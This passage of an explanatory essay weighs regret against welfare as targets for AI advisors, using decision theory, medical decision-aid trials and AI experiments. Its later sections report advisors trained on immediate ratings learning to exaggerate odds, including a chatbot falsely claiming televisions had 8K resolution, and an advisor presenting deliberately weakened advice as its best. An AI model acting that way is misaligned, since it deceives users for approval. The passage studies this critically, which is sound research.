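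Arntzenius's own arguments need only a weaker principle, which forbids foreseeable changes in desire that come merely from learning new evidence. If a friend who shares your beliefs and values learns something she can't tell you, but can still advise you what to do, you should follow her advice. A future self who differs from you only in what she has learned deserves the same trust. An ideal AI advisor would be in a similar position, since it would know more than the user and work from her values.

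The patient's hope comes from the passing of time and the young mother's gladness from love, so neither case refutes the weaker principle. But decision theorists disagree about how much weight foreseeable regret deserves. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce argues against Arntzenius that in puzzles where every option looks worse once a person has settled on it, she can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret.

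### When a choice changes the values that judge it

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative choices. The standard example is becoming a parent. Such a choice can change what a person values. It can also lead to an experience the person couldn't have imagined beforehand, so it seems they can't decide rationally whether they want it.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman can decide rationally about motherhood by relying on what others say about its value. One objection is that parents may be unreliable witnesses, because gladness that their own children exist shapes their judgment of parenthood. An AI advisor that learned about parenthood from parents' writing would have the same problem. It would do better to rely on parents' reports about their sleep, work, friendships and sense of meaning than on whether they say they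 would have children again.

Careers can change people's values too. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between police training and a job as a conservation officer. Her present values favor conservation because she values self-direction too much to enjoy police work, but she knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more. She could then favor police work, and may be slightly more content than she would have been in conservation.

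Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people toward an option without removing any others. A nudge passes if the people it affects would later judge themselves better off, given enough time and information and without irrational biases. An AI advisor's developer might find this test attractive, but Paul and Sunstein object that a nudge could pass only because it changed people's values. If a government nudges someone who prefers to be child-free into adopting, she may approve only because becoming a parent changed what she values.

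One fix is to require her approval both before and after the nudge, but Pettigrew shows that this can still fail. The numbers below are illustrative.

| When she judges | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After remaining child-free | 120 | 128 |

She slightly prefers parenthood at every point. If she adopts, she will be glad, and if she doesn't, she will regret it. But adopting also makes her value her whole life much less, at 12 instead of 120. Pettigrew thinks she should remain child-free and live with the slight regret. If such numbers are comparable, this case is also a counterexample to the combined principle that Harman considers.

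The case shows that regret can be a very poor measure of welfare when values change. Her regret, judged by the values she ends up with, is 0 if she adopts and 8 if she doesn't. An advisor that minimizes regret would therefore recommend adoption, which would spare her 8 units of regret but leave her valuing her life 108 units less. Minimizing average shortfall no longer gives the same advice as maximizing expected welfare, because the best available value depends on her choice. It is 12 if she adopts and 128 if she doesn't.

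Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Whoever decides now acts for the whole group, using a weighted average of how much each self values a possible life. Suppose someone values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. If she gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores

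¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38,

while remaining child-free scores 12, because her values would stay the same. Adopting is better, although she doesn't want to adopt now. For the woman in the table, the same weights give ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for adopting and 120 for remaining child-free, so she should not adopt, although she wants to.

The weights need not be precise in these cases. In the happy case, adopting is the better choice if the future self has more than a thirtieth of the weight. In the unhappy case, it is better only if the future self has less than about 7%. Pettigrew holds that each self normally deserves some weight, and that a past self who made sacrifices may deserve more. A person may give less weight to a future self she hardly recognizes as herself, and none to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent.

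Comparing the numbers is a more serious difficulty. If a unit of value to the future parent is worth only a tenth of a unit to her present self, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12.8 = 9.2 in the happy case, and she should remain child-free. Parents' strong feelings about their children don't determine how to convert one scale into the other.

Pettigrew's approach also implies that a government could legitimately nudge someone toward parenthood when she now prefers to be child-free. Many people would object to this from a government, and could object to it from an AI advisor too. Pettigrew acknowledges that outsiders may struggle to learn a person's weights, and that she may not have settled them herself. An advisor could tell Aneri how each job might change her values and ask how much her future values should count, without choosing the weights for her.

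Pettigrew (2018) concludes that reasoning from later gladness is always deeply mistaken, because it compares two lives from the viewpoint of one future self. He argues that we should instead compare how much each future self would value the life she actually has. Harman's more moderate view seems better for everyday choices. Spending an evening on a paper hardly changes anyone's values, so being glad about it later is still decent evidence that it was the better choice.

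### Choosing something other than happiness

An advisor might try to avoid these problems by recommending whatever a user expects to make her happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose this way. They questioned 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 US adults, and 633 Cornell students. For pairs of options, respondents said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

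In the scenarios where one option offered more money, people favored that option more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. In one scenario, a job paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep, while another paid $140,000 and allowed 6 hours. In Denver, 12% of people expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the higher-paying job, and only 1% did the reverse.

The answers matched less often on decisions that students considered important. In one scenario, they chose between following their passion and a more practical career. Among those who expected one option to make them happier, 35% chose the practical career although they expected to be happier following their passion. Only 3% did the reverse.

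The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice and explained 38% of the variation in choices. Adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. The most important of the other aspects were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

All the choices were hypothetical, and the study compared them with the happiness people expected, not the happiness they later felt. Asking each person both questions may also have exaggerated the gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier. The average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered the two questions.

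How to interpret such a choice depends on the account of welfare. For a hedonist, a student who chooses the practical career is either making a mistake or giving up some of her own welfare for something else, such as her family's happiness. A desire theorist can say that she may be choosing well for herself, because she wants more than happiness. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* also raises the possibility that such choices are not mistakes. An advisor should therefore ask a user separately which job she would choose and which would make her happier. If the answers differ, the reason matters, because she may need the higher salary to support her parents, or she may only be paying too much attention to a number that is easy to compare.

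### Regret as evidence of what a person values

If a user takes the better-paid job, her choice alone can't show whether she values money more than sleep or values sleep more and chose badly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described the general problem using a reward *R*, which represents what a person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behavior. Observers see only the behavior, *p*(*R*), and many pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same behavior. In the extreme case, a perfectly rational person who wants something acts exactly like a perfectly irrational person who wants to avoid it.

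An AI system needs an assumption to choose between these explanations, and it cannot get that assumption from observing behavior. Armstrong proposes assuming that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about what they value. If the user takes the better-paid job and later regrets the lost sleep, her regret would be evidence that she valued the sleep more and chose badly. Armstrong calls the assumption normative because it helps define what her values are.

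Armstrong gives the example of someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. If her words express her values, she prefers the sword. An odder explanation is that she might want to lie about her preference but be extremely bad at lying. If she also tries to get the sword whenever she can, the simplest explanation is that she wants it and acts sensibly.

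The proposal depends on knowing when regret is sincere. Someone may hide her disappointment from a beloved relative who gave her the iPhone, or may really be talking about another present. An AI system could use complicated rules to decide when to believe her, but it would again struggle to tell her values from her errors. Armstrong suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, and perhaps studying how the brain and body respond to genuine regret.

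Even sincere regret can be misread. In the sword example, it shows which of two outcomes the person prefers. Similarly, if the user's venture fails and she regrets leaving her old job, her regret shows that she prefers the job to a failed company, which the advisor already knew. It doesn't show that she values the job more than a 0.7 chance of success. A system that drew this conclusion would become too cautious after every reasonable risk that went badly. Armstrong also warns that the assumption needs balancing with others, because a system that relied on it alone could end up minimizing regret.

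## What medical decision aids show about regret and good decisions

Patients often have several reasonable treatments to choose from, and even a careful choice can lead to a serious side effect. Researchers have developed decision aids for these patients, which describe the options with their risks and benefits and help the patient weigh them. To test these tools, researchers first had to define a good decision. The definition they settled on doesn't depend on whether the patient regrets her choice or how well her life goes afterwards.

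### How a decision aid works

Decision aids can be pamphlets, videos or websites. They supplement rather than replace a consultation with a clinician, according to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research.

Early-stage breast cancer is a typical case, because neither of the two main operations is clearly better. In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making*, Speck, Neuman and colleagues (2016) used a decision aid for this choice that drew on existing ones. It describes mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which saves the breast and is usually combined with radiation.

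The aid also gives the facts a patient needs to compare a mastectomy with a lumpectomy and radiation. Women live equally long after either treatment. Within ten years, the cancer returns locally in about 8 of 100 women after a mastectomy and in about 10 of 100 after a lumpectomy with radiation. If it returns in the breast after a lumpectomy, a mastectomy can usually treat it.

The patient then has to decide which differences matter most to her. One woman may accept losing her breast to avoid radiation and lower her risk of recurrence by 2 in 100. Another may care more about keeping her breast, and both can be choosing well. But a woman who wants a mastectomy because she thinks it will help her live longer is mistaken about a fact, and she can learn this from the aid before the operation.

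### What the trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) updates Cochrane's review of this research. It includes 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 different decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

The review measured success mainly by whether patients made informed choices that fitted their values and by how well the decision process went. It treated regret as a possible adverse effect.

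| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as many patients | 1.61 to 2.34 times | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as many patients | 1.44 to 2.13 times | 21 | Moderate |
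| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 lower | 58 | High |
| Conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many patients | 0.59 to 0.88 times | 21 | High |
| Regret | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 | High |

"Conflict" here means decisional conflict, a patient's uncertainty about what to do. Feeling uninformed and having unclear values are two of its sources.

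If 40 of 100 patients under usual care made an informed choice that fitted their values, about 70 of 100 would do so with a decision aid. Cochrane is only moderately confident in this result because few of the trials measured it.

Patients who used decision aids knew more and probably made choices that suited them better, but they regretted their choices about as much as other patients regretted theirs. One reason may be how researchers measure regret.

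### The Decision Regret Scale

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, tested a five-item questionnaire on four groups of patients who had made different health decisions. Patients rate their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers convert these ratings to scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, reversing the order for the two negative statements. The average of the five scores is the patient's regret, where 0 means none.

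Suppose a man has his prostate removed because of cancer and is incontinent afterwards, but still thinks that surgery was the right choice.

| Statement, in short | His answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was right | Agree (2) | 25 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree (4) | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | Agree (2) | 25 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Agree (2) | 75 |
| The decision was wise | Agree (2) | 25 |

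His average is 175 ÷ 5 = 35. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) classifies scores of 30 or more as moderate to strong regret, so the man falls into this group although he says he does not regret his choice. The scale counts some bad outcomes as regret, because strongly agreeing that the choice had harmed him would give him a score of 20, which the paper calls mild regret, even if he gave the most favorable answer to every other statement.

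Becerra-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for high regret. Some studies use 10 points and others 25, so their percentages are hard to compare. The scoring instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a guide to using the scale, are also incomplete. They tell researchers to add up the scores but omit reversing the negative statements and dividing by five. A researcher who followed them literally would give the most satisfied patient possible a score of 200.

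Brehaut and colleagues found that patients answered the five items consistently, and that those with more regret were less satisfied with their decisions (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60). The correlation with overall quality of life was much weaker, at −0.25 to −0.27, so regret accounted for only about 7% of the differences in quality of life between patients. A developer who used the scale to evaluate an AI advisor would learn more about users' satisfaction with a decision than about how their lives were going.

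### How much regret patients report

Becerra-Perez and colleagues surveyed 258 Canadian patients two weeks after they made a decision with a family doctor. The average regret score was 11.7. Forty-three percent of patients scored 0, 45% scored between 5 and 25, and 12% scored 30 or more. Many of the decisions were routine, such as arranging follow-up care, but scores can also be low after serious treatment. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* reports an average score of 11 among 108 men at least two years after radiotherapy for prostate cancer.

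Some patients regret their decisions much more. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports an average regret score of 28.8 among 1,373 Canadians with chronic pain, and half of them had what the researchers considered an important level of regret. Each person answered about the hardest decision they had made from a list of ten, so these figures probably overstate their regret about decisions in general.

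When regret scores are already low, a decision aid can't reduce them much. In the family-doctor study, no tool could have improved the score of the 43% of patients who already had 0. An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people. If a decision aid lowered the scores of the most regretful 12% by 20 points each and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 2.4 points. The confidence interval in Cochrane's review includes a reduction of that size. The trials show that decision aids don't greatly reduce average regret, but not whether they help the patients who would otherwise regret their choice most.

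### Why patients regret well-made choices

In the family-doctor study, decisional conflict was the strongest predictor of regret. Of the patients who had substantial conflict just after the consultation, 22% scored 30 or more for regret two weeks later, compared with 9% of the others. Older patients and those with less education tended to have more regret, as did patients who saw a male doctor or a doctor still in training.

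Conflict came before regret in this study but may not have caused it, since a hard decision between two unattractive treatments can produce both. The trials also give some reason to doubt that conflict causes regret, because decision aids clearly reduced two sources of conflict but had little effect on regret.

Side effects seem to strongly influence whether patients regret a treatment decision. Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues (2026), in *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, followed 419 men in Germany and Austria for a year after surgery to remove the prostate. Their regret scores averaged only 9.0, but men with marked urinary symptoms had more than twice the odds of scoring 10 or more, and men with marked sexual problems had about three times the odds. Fifty-four percent said their erectile function was worse than they had expected, while only 10% said this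 about their cancer control.

A rise in the blood marker that signals returning cancer did not predict regret. This is weak evidence that recurrence doesn't matter to patients, because only 26 men had such a rise and a year is a short time. A man with a slightly raised marker may feel well, whereas incontinence affects a man every day.

Regret over a side effect, like regret over a failed venture, doesn't show that the choice was a mistake. A decision aid that warns patients about side effects can keep those who have them from feeling misled, but they may still compare their lives with the lives they might have had after another treatment.

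Regret also reflects circumstances that have little to do with the choice. In *Decision regret in patients with rectal cancer undergoing multimodal therapy*, average regret scores were between 20 and 24. Patients with financial difficulties, depression or anxiety regretted their radiotherapy more, and those who had taken a larger part in the decision regretted it less. The correlations were modest, and they can't show which came first. Depression may make people judge an old decision more harshly, but regret may also contribute to depression.

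### Decision quality as a third target

These problems with regret help explain why decision-aid researchers measure decision quality, or how well informed a choice was and how well it fits the chooser's values, whatever the outcome. The *Ottawa Decision Support Framework (ODSF) Decisional Needs Coding Manual* (Hoefel, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) describes a good decision as one that is informed and matches the features the person values most.

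An AI advisor could aim at decision quality instead of regret or welfare. In the job example, it would check that the user knows the venture has a 0.7 chance of success and what she would lose if it failed, and ask how much she cares about security, income and building something new. If she understands the odds and values security most, staying is a good decision for her. Leaving because she thinks success is almost certain would be a bad decision, even if the venture succeeds.

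Decision quality is a practical target because a developer can measure it on the day of the choice, by testing the user's knowledge and comparing her choice with her stated priorities. There is no need to wait five years to learn whether the company survived, and luck doesn't affect the result. The user also decides for herself what matters in her life, so the advisor needs no theory of welfare. The Cochrane review suggests that a fairly simple tool can improve decision quality.

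Decision quality is still difficult to measure. *Development and psychometric properties of a brief measure of subjective decision quality* (2014) notes that researchers have developed many tests of patients' knowledge and of the fit between values and choices, but have reached little consensus on how to measure whether patients themselves feel they decided well. Tests of fit also depend on when researchers ask patients about their values. A patient who has already chosen a mastectomy may say that avoiding radiation was always her priority, and adjusting stated values in this way would make almost any choice look consistent with them. Asking before the choice reduces this problem, but the questions may influence her answers.

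A more serious objection is that someone can make an informed choice that fits her values and still be worse off than she needed to be. Take the user who expects to feel 30 units of regret if her venture fails, but would feel only 15. She can know all the odds and stay in her job because that fits her stated values, yet leaving would have made her better off by 1.5 units on average.

A defender of decision quality could fairly answer that she wasn't fully informed, because she didn't know how people feel after a company fails. But an advisor that must correct her forecasts of her own feelings before it counts her as informed is already trying to work out which option would be better for her. The more it corrects those forecasts, the closer decision quality comes to expected welfare.

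The evidence on outcomes doesn't settle the matter either. *The impact of patient participation in health decisions within medical encounters* (2016) starts by noting that the moral arguments for involving patients are compelling, but that nobody had systematically explored how involvement is linked to health outcomes. Stacey and colleagues still call for more research on whether decision aids help patients keep to the treatment they choose.

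Decision quality therefore works better as a minimum standard than as an advisor's only aim. If a user misunderstands the odds or chooses against her own priorities, the advisor has a clear reason to step in, whichever other target its developer prefers. But meeting this standard doesn't show that the choice will be good for her, so the developer still needs to find out how such choices turn out, and the advisor should question forecasts that seem wrong.

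### Making people think about regret

Some researchers have tried to improve health decisions by drawing attention to regret beforehand. Speck and colleagues tested this by adding information about regret to their breast cancer decision aid. They asked 184 healthy women, mostly students with an average age of 22, to imagine choosing between the operations. Of those who read the standard version, 77% chose a lumpectomy, compared with 91% of those who read the version with information about regret.

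According to the added text, 24.1% of women who chose a mastectomy had regretted it, a figure from a study of 449 women five years after surgery. The text also included a warning that a woman might regret a mastectomy more if she learned that someone with a similar cancer had kept her breast and stayed free of cancer. The warning left out the opposite case, in which a woman whose cancer returns after a lumpectomy could wish she had chosen a mastectomy.

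The experiment shows that information about regret can change a hypothetical choice, but not that it makes the choice better. The women who regretted a mastectomy might have regretted a lumpectomy too. For a fair comparison, a decision aid would have to include how common and how strong regret was after each operation among similar patients.

Most research on anticipated regret concerns choices where doctors agree on what people should do. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants. People were more likely to do something, such as get vaccinated, if they expected to regret *not* doing it, and less likely if they expected to regret doing it. Overall, anticipated regret correlated at 0.50 with people's intentions and 0.29 with their behavior. It predicted intentions better than people's beliefs about how likely or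 severe a health problem was did.

The vaccination studies also bear on the dispute over omission bias. In nine of the ten studies that asked about both, people expected to regret skipping a vaccine more than getting it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that medical advice makes inaction harder to justify. If so, other people's recommendations partly determine which choice someone expects to regret more, and an AI advisor's recommendation could have the same effect.

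A correlation of 0.29 means that anticipated regret accounts for about 8% of the variation in behavior. Most of the research was correlational, so much of that 8% could arise because people who already plan to get vaccinated also expect to regret missing the appointment. Brewer and colleagues also excluded choices that depend on individual preference, including elective surgery and fertility treatment. We can therefore learn little from their results about decisions such as whether to leave a job, where no guideline identifies the right answer.

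Experiments are less encouraging. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)* describes a study in which Sandberg and Conner invited women to cervical screening and sent some of them a questionnaire about their attitudes, with or without two questions about regret. Among women who returned the questionnaire, 65% of those asked about regret attended, compared with 44% of the others. But these women may have been keener on screening to begin with. When the researchers counted everyone they had contacted, the questionnaire increased attendance but the regret questions had no added effect. Attendance was 26% in both questionnaire groups and 21% among women who got no questionnaire.

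A much larger trial had the opposite effect from the one its designers wanted. In *Anticipated Regret and Organ Donor Registration*, O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) mailed an organ donor registration form to 14,509 adults in Scotland. One group received a short survey about themselves and their experience of donation. Two other groups also answered questions about their attitudes to donation. A fourth group answered the attitude questions and rated how much they would regret not registering.

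In a small earlier study, 21.8% of people who answered the regret questions later said they had registered as donors, compared with 13% and 7.9% in two groups that did not answer them. This time the researchers checked the official register after six months. Among the 9,139 people in the main analysis, who had not been registered beforehand, 4.51% of the regret group had joined, compared with 6.39% of those who got the short survey, or about 19 fewer donors for every 1,000 people contacted.

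The regret questions may not have caused the lower registration rate. The longer questionnaires also asked whether organ donation was disgusting and whether doctors might try less hard to save a registered donor. O'Carroll and colleagues think such questions may have given people reasons not to register. The two groups that answered these questions without the regret questions also registered less often than the short-survey group, although chance could explain those differences.

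Among people in the regret group who completed the questions, 50% of those who expected more regret joined the register, compared with 15% of those who expected less. But the comparison between randomly chosen groups showed that the questionnaire as a whole had put people off registering. If O'Carroll and colleagues had looked only at the people who completed the regret questions, they could have concluded that asking about regret was an excellent way to recruit donors.

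## What experiments with AI advisors have found

Experiments with AI advisors have rarely measured both regret and welfare. Most record whether users follow the advice or how they rate it. Levy and Sarne came closer to comparing the two in an early experiment, reported in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* (2016). They built one computer advisor to raise people's earnings and another around a measure similar to regret, and tested both in the same game.

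### An advisor built around regret

In the game, a buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for a used car. Only the seller knows the car's value, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. The seller accepts if the offer is above that value. The buyer can then multiply the value by a known factor *x*, for example because she knows a gifted mechanic. If the car was worth *v* and she paid *O*, her profit is *xv* − *O*.

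Most people bid badly because they overlook what the seller's acceptance tells them. The seller accepts an offer of *O* only when the car is worth less than *O*, so the buyer gets a car worth *O*/2 on average. The probability of acceptance is *O*/1,000, so her expected profit is

(*O*/1,000) × (*xO*/2 − *O*) = *O*²(*x* − 2)/2,000.

If *x* is below 2, every offer loses money on average, so she should offer nothing. If *x* is above 2, she should offer the full $1,000. People find both recommendations hard to accept.

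The regret-based advisor first asked the user what she planned to offer. It then chose the advice *y* with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*w*) × *B*(*V*(*y*, *w*) − *V*(*I*, *w*)).

Here *w* is a possible value of the car, *p*(*w*) is its probability, *I* is the user's planned offer, and *V* is the profit from an offer. The function *B* rescales the difference in profit and gives losses more weight than equal gains.

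Unlike the shortfall, this index compares the advice with the user's own plan rather than with the best available option. Regret theory gives large differences extra weight, but *B* flattens as differences grow, so doubling a difference less than doubles its weight. The index therefore favors advice that often beats the user's plan by a little.

Suppose *x* is 1.5 and the user plans to offer $600, which loses $90 on average. Offering nothing would avoid that loss, but it would turn out better than her plan only 40% of the time. Offering $500 would turn out better 50% of the time, although it still loses $62.50 on average. An advisor that considered only how often she would be glad she had listened would recommend offering $500 over offering nothing.

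The profit-based advisor first recommended offers that people find natural, $300 when *x* was below 2 and $700 when it was above. Each later recommendation moved $30 closer to the best offer. Levy and Sarne expected sensible-looking early advice to make users more willing to accept strange-looking advice later.

In the experiment, 500 people recruited online played 25 rounds each, in five groups of 100. One group had no advisor, and another had an advisor that always recommended the best offer. A third had an advisor from earlier research, designed for a single round. The other two groups had the new advisors. After each round, people with an advisor saw what both their own offer and the advised offer would have earned, so they always learned how the option they rejected would have turned out.

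| Advisor | Advice that users followed |
|---|---|
| Always recommends the best offer | 25% |
| Designed for a single round | 35% |
| Regret-based | 37% |
| Profit-based | 38% |

Average profit was 55% to 71% higher with the profit-based advisor than in the other groups. Both new advisors did 32% to 50% better than the two older ones on the question about overall satisfaction.

Levy and Sarne conclude that profit and satisfaction are largely unrelated. The single-round advisor's results support this, because its users earned less than those who always received the best advice but were more satisfied. However, users of the profit-based advisor earned much more than users of the regret-based one and were not significantly less satisfied, so there was little reason to choose the regret-based advisor in this game.

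The experiment used only one game, and it measured satisfaction instead of asking people how much regret they felt. Luck also tends to even out over 25 rounds, and an advisor can make up for weak early advice, whereas a career advisor may get only one chance. Under the profit-based method, the advisor presented every recommendation as its best, even when it was deliberately holding back a better one. A user who discovered this would have good reason to stop trusting it.

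### Advice that people will follow

In the car game, people followed the best advice only a quarter of the time, so a developer might prefer weaker advice that more people would accept. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked people which kind of advice an app should give.

The scenarios involved catching a flight, investing for retirement, training for a race and living more healthily. Some participants saw two recommendations. One would give users who followed it a 90% chance of reaching their goal, but only 15% of users would follow it. The other would give them a 15% chance, but 90% would follow it. Other participants saw a smaller trade-off, with 60% and 45% in place of 90% and 15%. Users who ignored the advice had a 1% chance of success.

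Of the 817 people in the analysis, 81% preferred the more effective advice. The share was 90% for catching a flight and about 74% for both the race and healthy living. It varied little whether people answered as the app's developer (78%), its user (80%) or someone judging which advice was more ethical (83%).

But the two recommendations would help almost the same number of people. In the 90% and 15% version, if 1,000 people used the app, about 144 would succeed if it gave the more effective advice, including those who succeeded without following it. About 136 would succeed if it gave the more popular advice. The study therefore can't show whether people would still prefer the more effective advice if the popular advice helped many more users.

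The researchers also excluded almost half of the 1,589 people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check or misunderstanding the probabilities. The remaining participants said what an app should show but did not have to follow its advice. The car game suggests that people who want the best advice in principle may still reject it when it looks wrong.

An advisor that can hold a conversation has an easier choice than an app with a single screen. Suppose the user in the job example has a 30% chance of following advice to leave, which would raise her expected welfare by 6 units, and an 80% chance of following advice to work on the venture part-time, which would raise it by 3. If the advisor could make only one recommendation, the part-time plan would be better, because its expected gain is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units, compared with 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for leaving. But in a conversation, the advisor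 can tell her that leaving looks best and then suggest the part-time plan if she isn't willing to leave. This could give her the benefit of both recommendations without misleading her.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

A developer who trains an advisor on human feedback usually collects ratings as soon as a conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* how such early ratings can teach the advisor to be too optimistic.

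Suppose the evidence gives the user's venture only a 0.3 chance of success. It would then be worth 24 units on average, compared with 50 for her job. Training on immediate ratings could go wrong as follows:

1. An honest reply gives her the 0.3 estimate and recommends staying. She expects 50 units and rates the reply on that basis.
2. An optimistic reply claims that the chance is 0.9. She decides to leave, expects 72 units, and gives a higher rating.
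3. Training makes replies like the higher-rated one more common, so the advisor learns to exaggerate.

The rating reflects what the user *expects* to happen, and what the advisor says can change her expectations even if nobody intended to mislead her.

Liang and colleagues add a step between the user's decision and the evaluator's rating. A language model simulates what happens next, using the facts and not the advisor's account of them, and the evaluator sees the outcome. In the example, the simulated venture would fail 70% of the time. The optimistic reply would lead to an average of 24 units and the honest reply to 50, so training would favor honesty. The advisor can still influence what the user chooses, but it can't make the simulated results of that choice look better.

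The researchers argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation contains errors, because the advisor's words don't affect those errors. They are right about the incentive, but an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. If it gave the venture a 0.7 chance of success when the evidence supported 0.3, training would favor telling her to leave.

The experiments compared training on immediate ratings with training on simulated outcomes, using small language models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played the users, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. In the shopping tests, training on immediate ratings raised users' satisfaction but made their results steadily worse. One chatbot trained this way told a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the available sets had it, when neither did.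 A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes truthfully said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about the features and prices of three products. Participants chose a product or decided not to buy, then rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Afterward, everyone rated the chatbot again in hindsight, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

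The researchers also scored each result. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the participant paid, so buying the cheapest scored 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
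| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, but much less satisfied with the first one after learning the facts. Immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility. Ratings from the end of the conversation alone would not have shown a developer that the chatbot's users were doing badly.

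The results are strong evidence for hindsight ratings, but they provide little evidence about whether an advisor should minimize regret or maximize welfare. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement that anyone could check, and "regret" meant returning the product. A television without the required 8K resolution scored −1 and gave the buyer an obvious reason to return it, so regret and welfare could hardly diverge. They could diverge more easily for people who didn't buy. Someone who rejected a suitable television missed out on up to 1 point, but received no further information and had nothing to return.

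A career decision would also be much harder to simulate. In the shopping study, the simulation needed only the product's features. For the user's venture, it would have to predict how the company performed, how she lived during those years and how she felt about it later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with many stages will need more adaptable simulations. The simplest alternative is to ask users afterward what happened, but a developer may have to wait years for a rating.

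### Regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's search of 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The paper treats it as one sign of harm when users return to say that they regret taking Claude's advice.

An outside observer usually can't tell what a user's values are, but a message like "I can't believe I listened to what you said" suggests that the user regrets acting against them. The researchers grouped together about 50 of these conversations in which users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped to write. Many regretted it immediately. Some said the message didn't sound like them, and some reported that it had led to a rejection or made a conflict worse.

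An automated classifier found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. It found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and perhaps acted on it, in 0.048%. These figures cover more than regret, so they don't show exactly how often users expressed it.

The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation as the advice. Someone who regrets sending a message a few days later may start a new conversation or never mention it. A user who quits her job on bad advice might not regret it for years. People can also be harmed without noticing. Most users who had adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, still held them and expressed no regret.

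Voiced regret can also overstate harm. A person may regret a message ending a relationship as soon as she sends it, but be glad about it a month later. The study also has no comparison group of people who wrote such messages without help, some of whom presumably regretted them too. The figures can help developers find conversations that deserve attention, but they don't measure the rate of bad advice.

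Users' immediate ratings would be even less useful for finding the harm, because users tended to rate the risky conversations higher. Approval was lower among users who had acted against their values, but this is partly because the classifier often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings for use in training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and checked which ones the model rated highest. Its developers had trained it to rate helpful, honest and harmless replies highly, but choosing its top-rated replies did not greatly change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment.

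Anthropic notes that people in these conversations usually asked Claude what to do or told it to write the message, and Claude complied without pressuring them. An advisor could therefore cause regret by doing exactly what the user asked.

### Flattery and longer-term help

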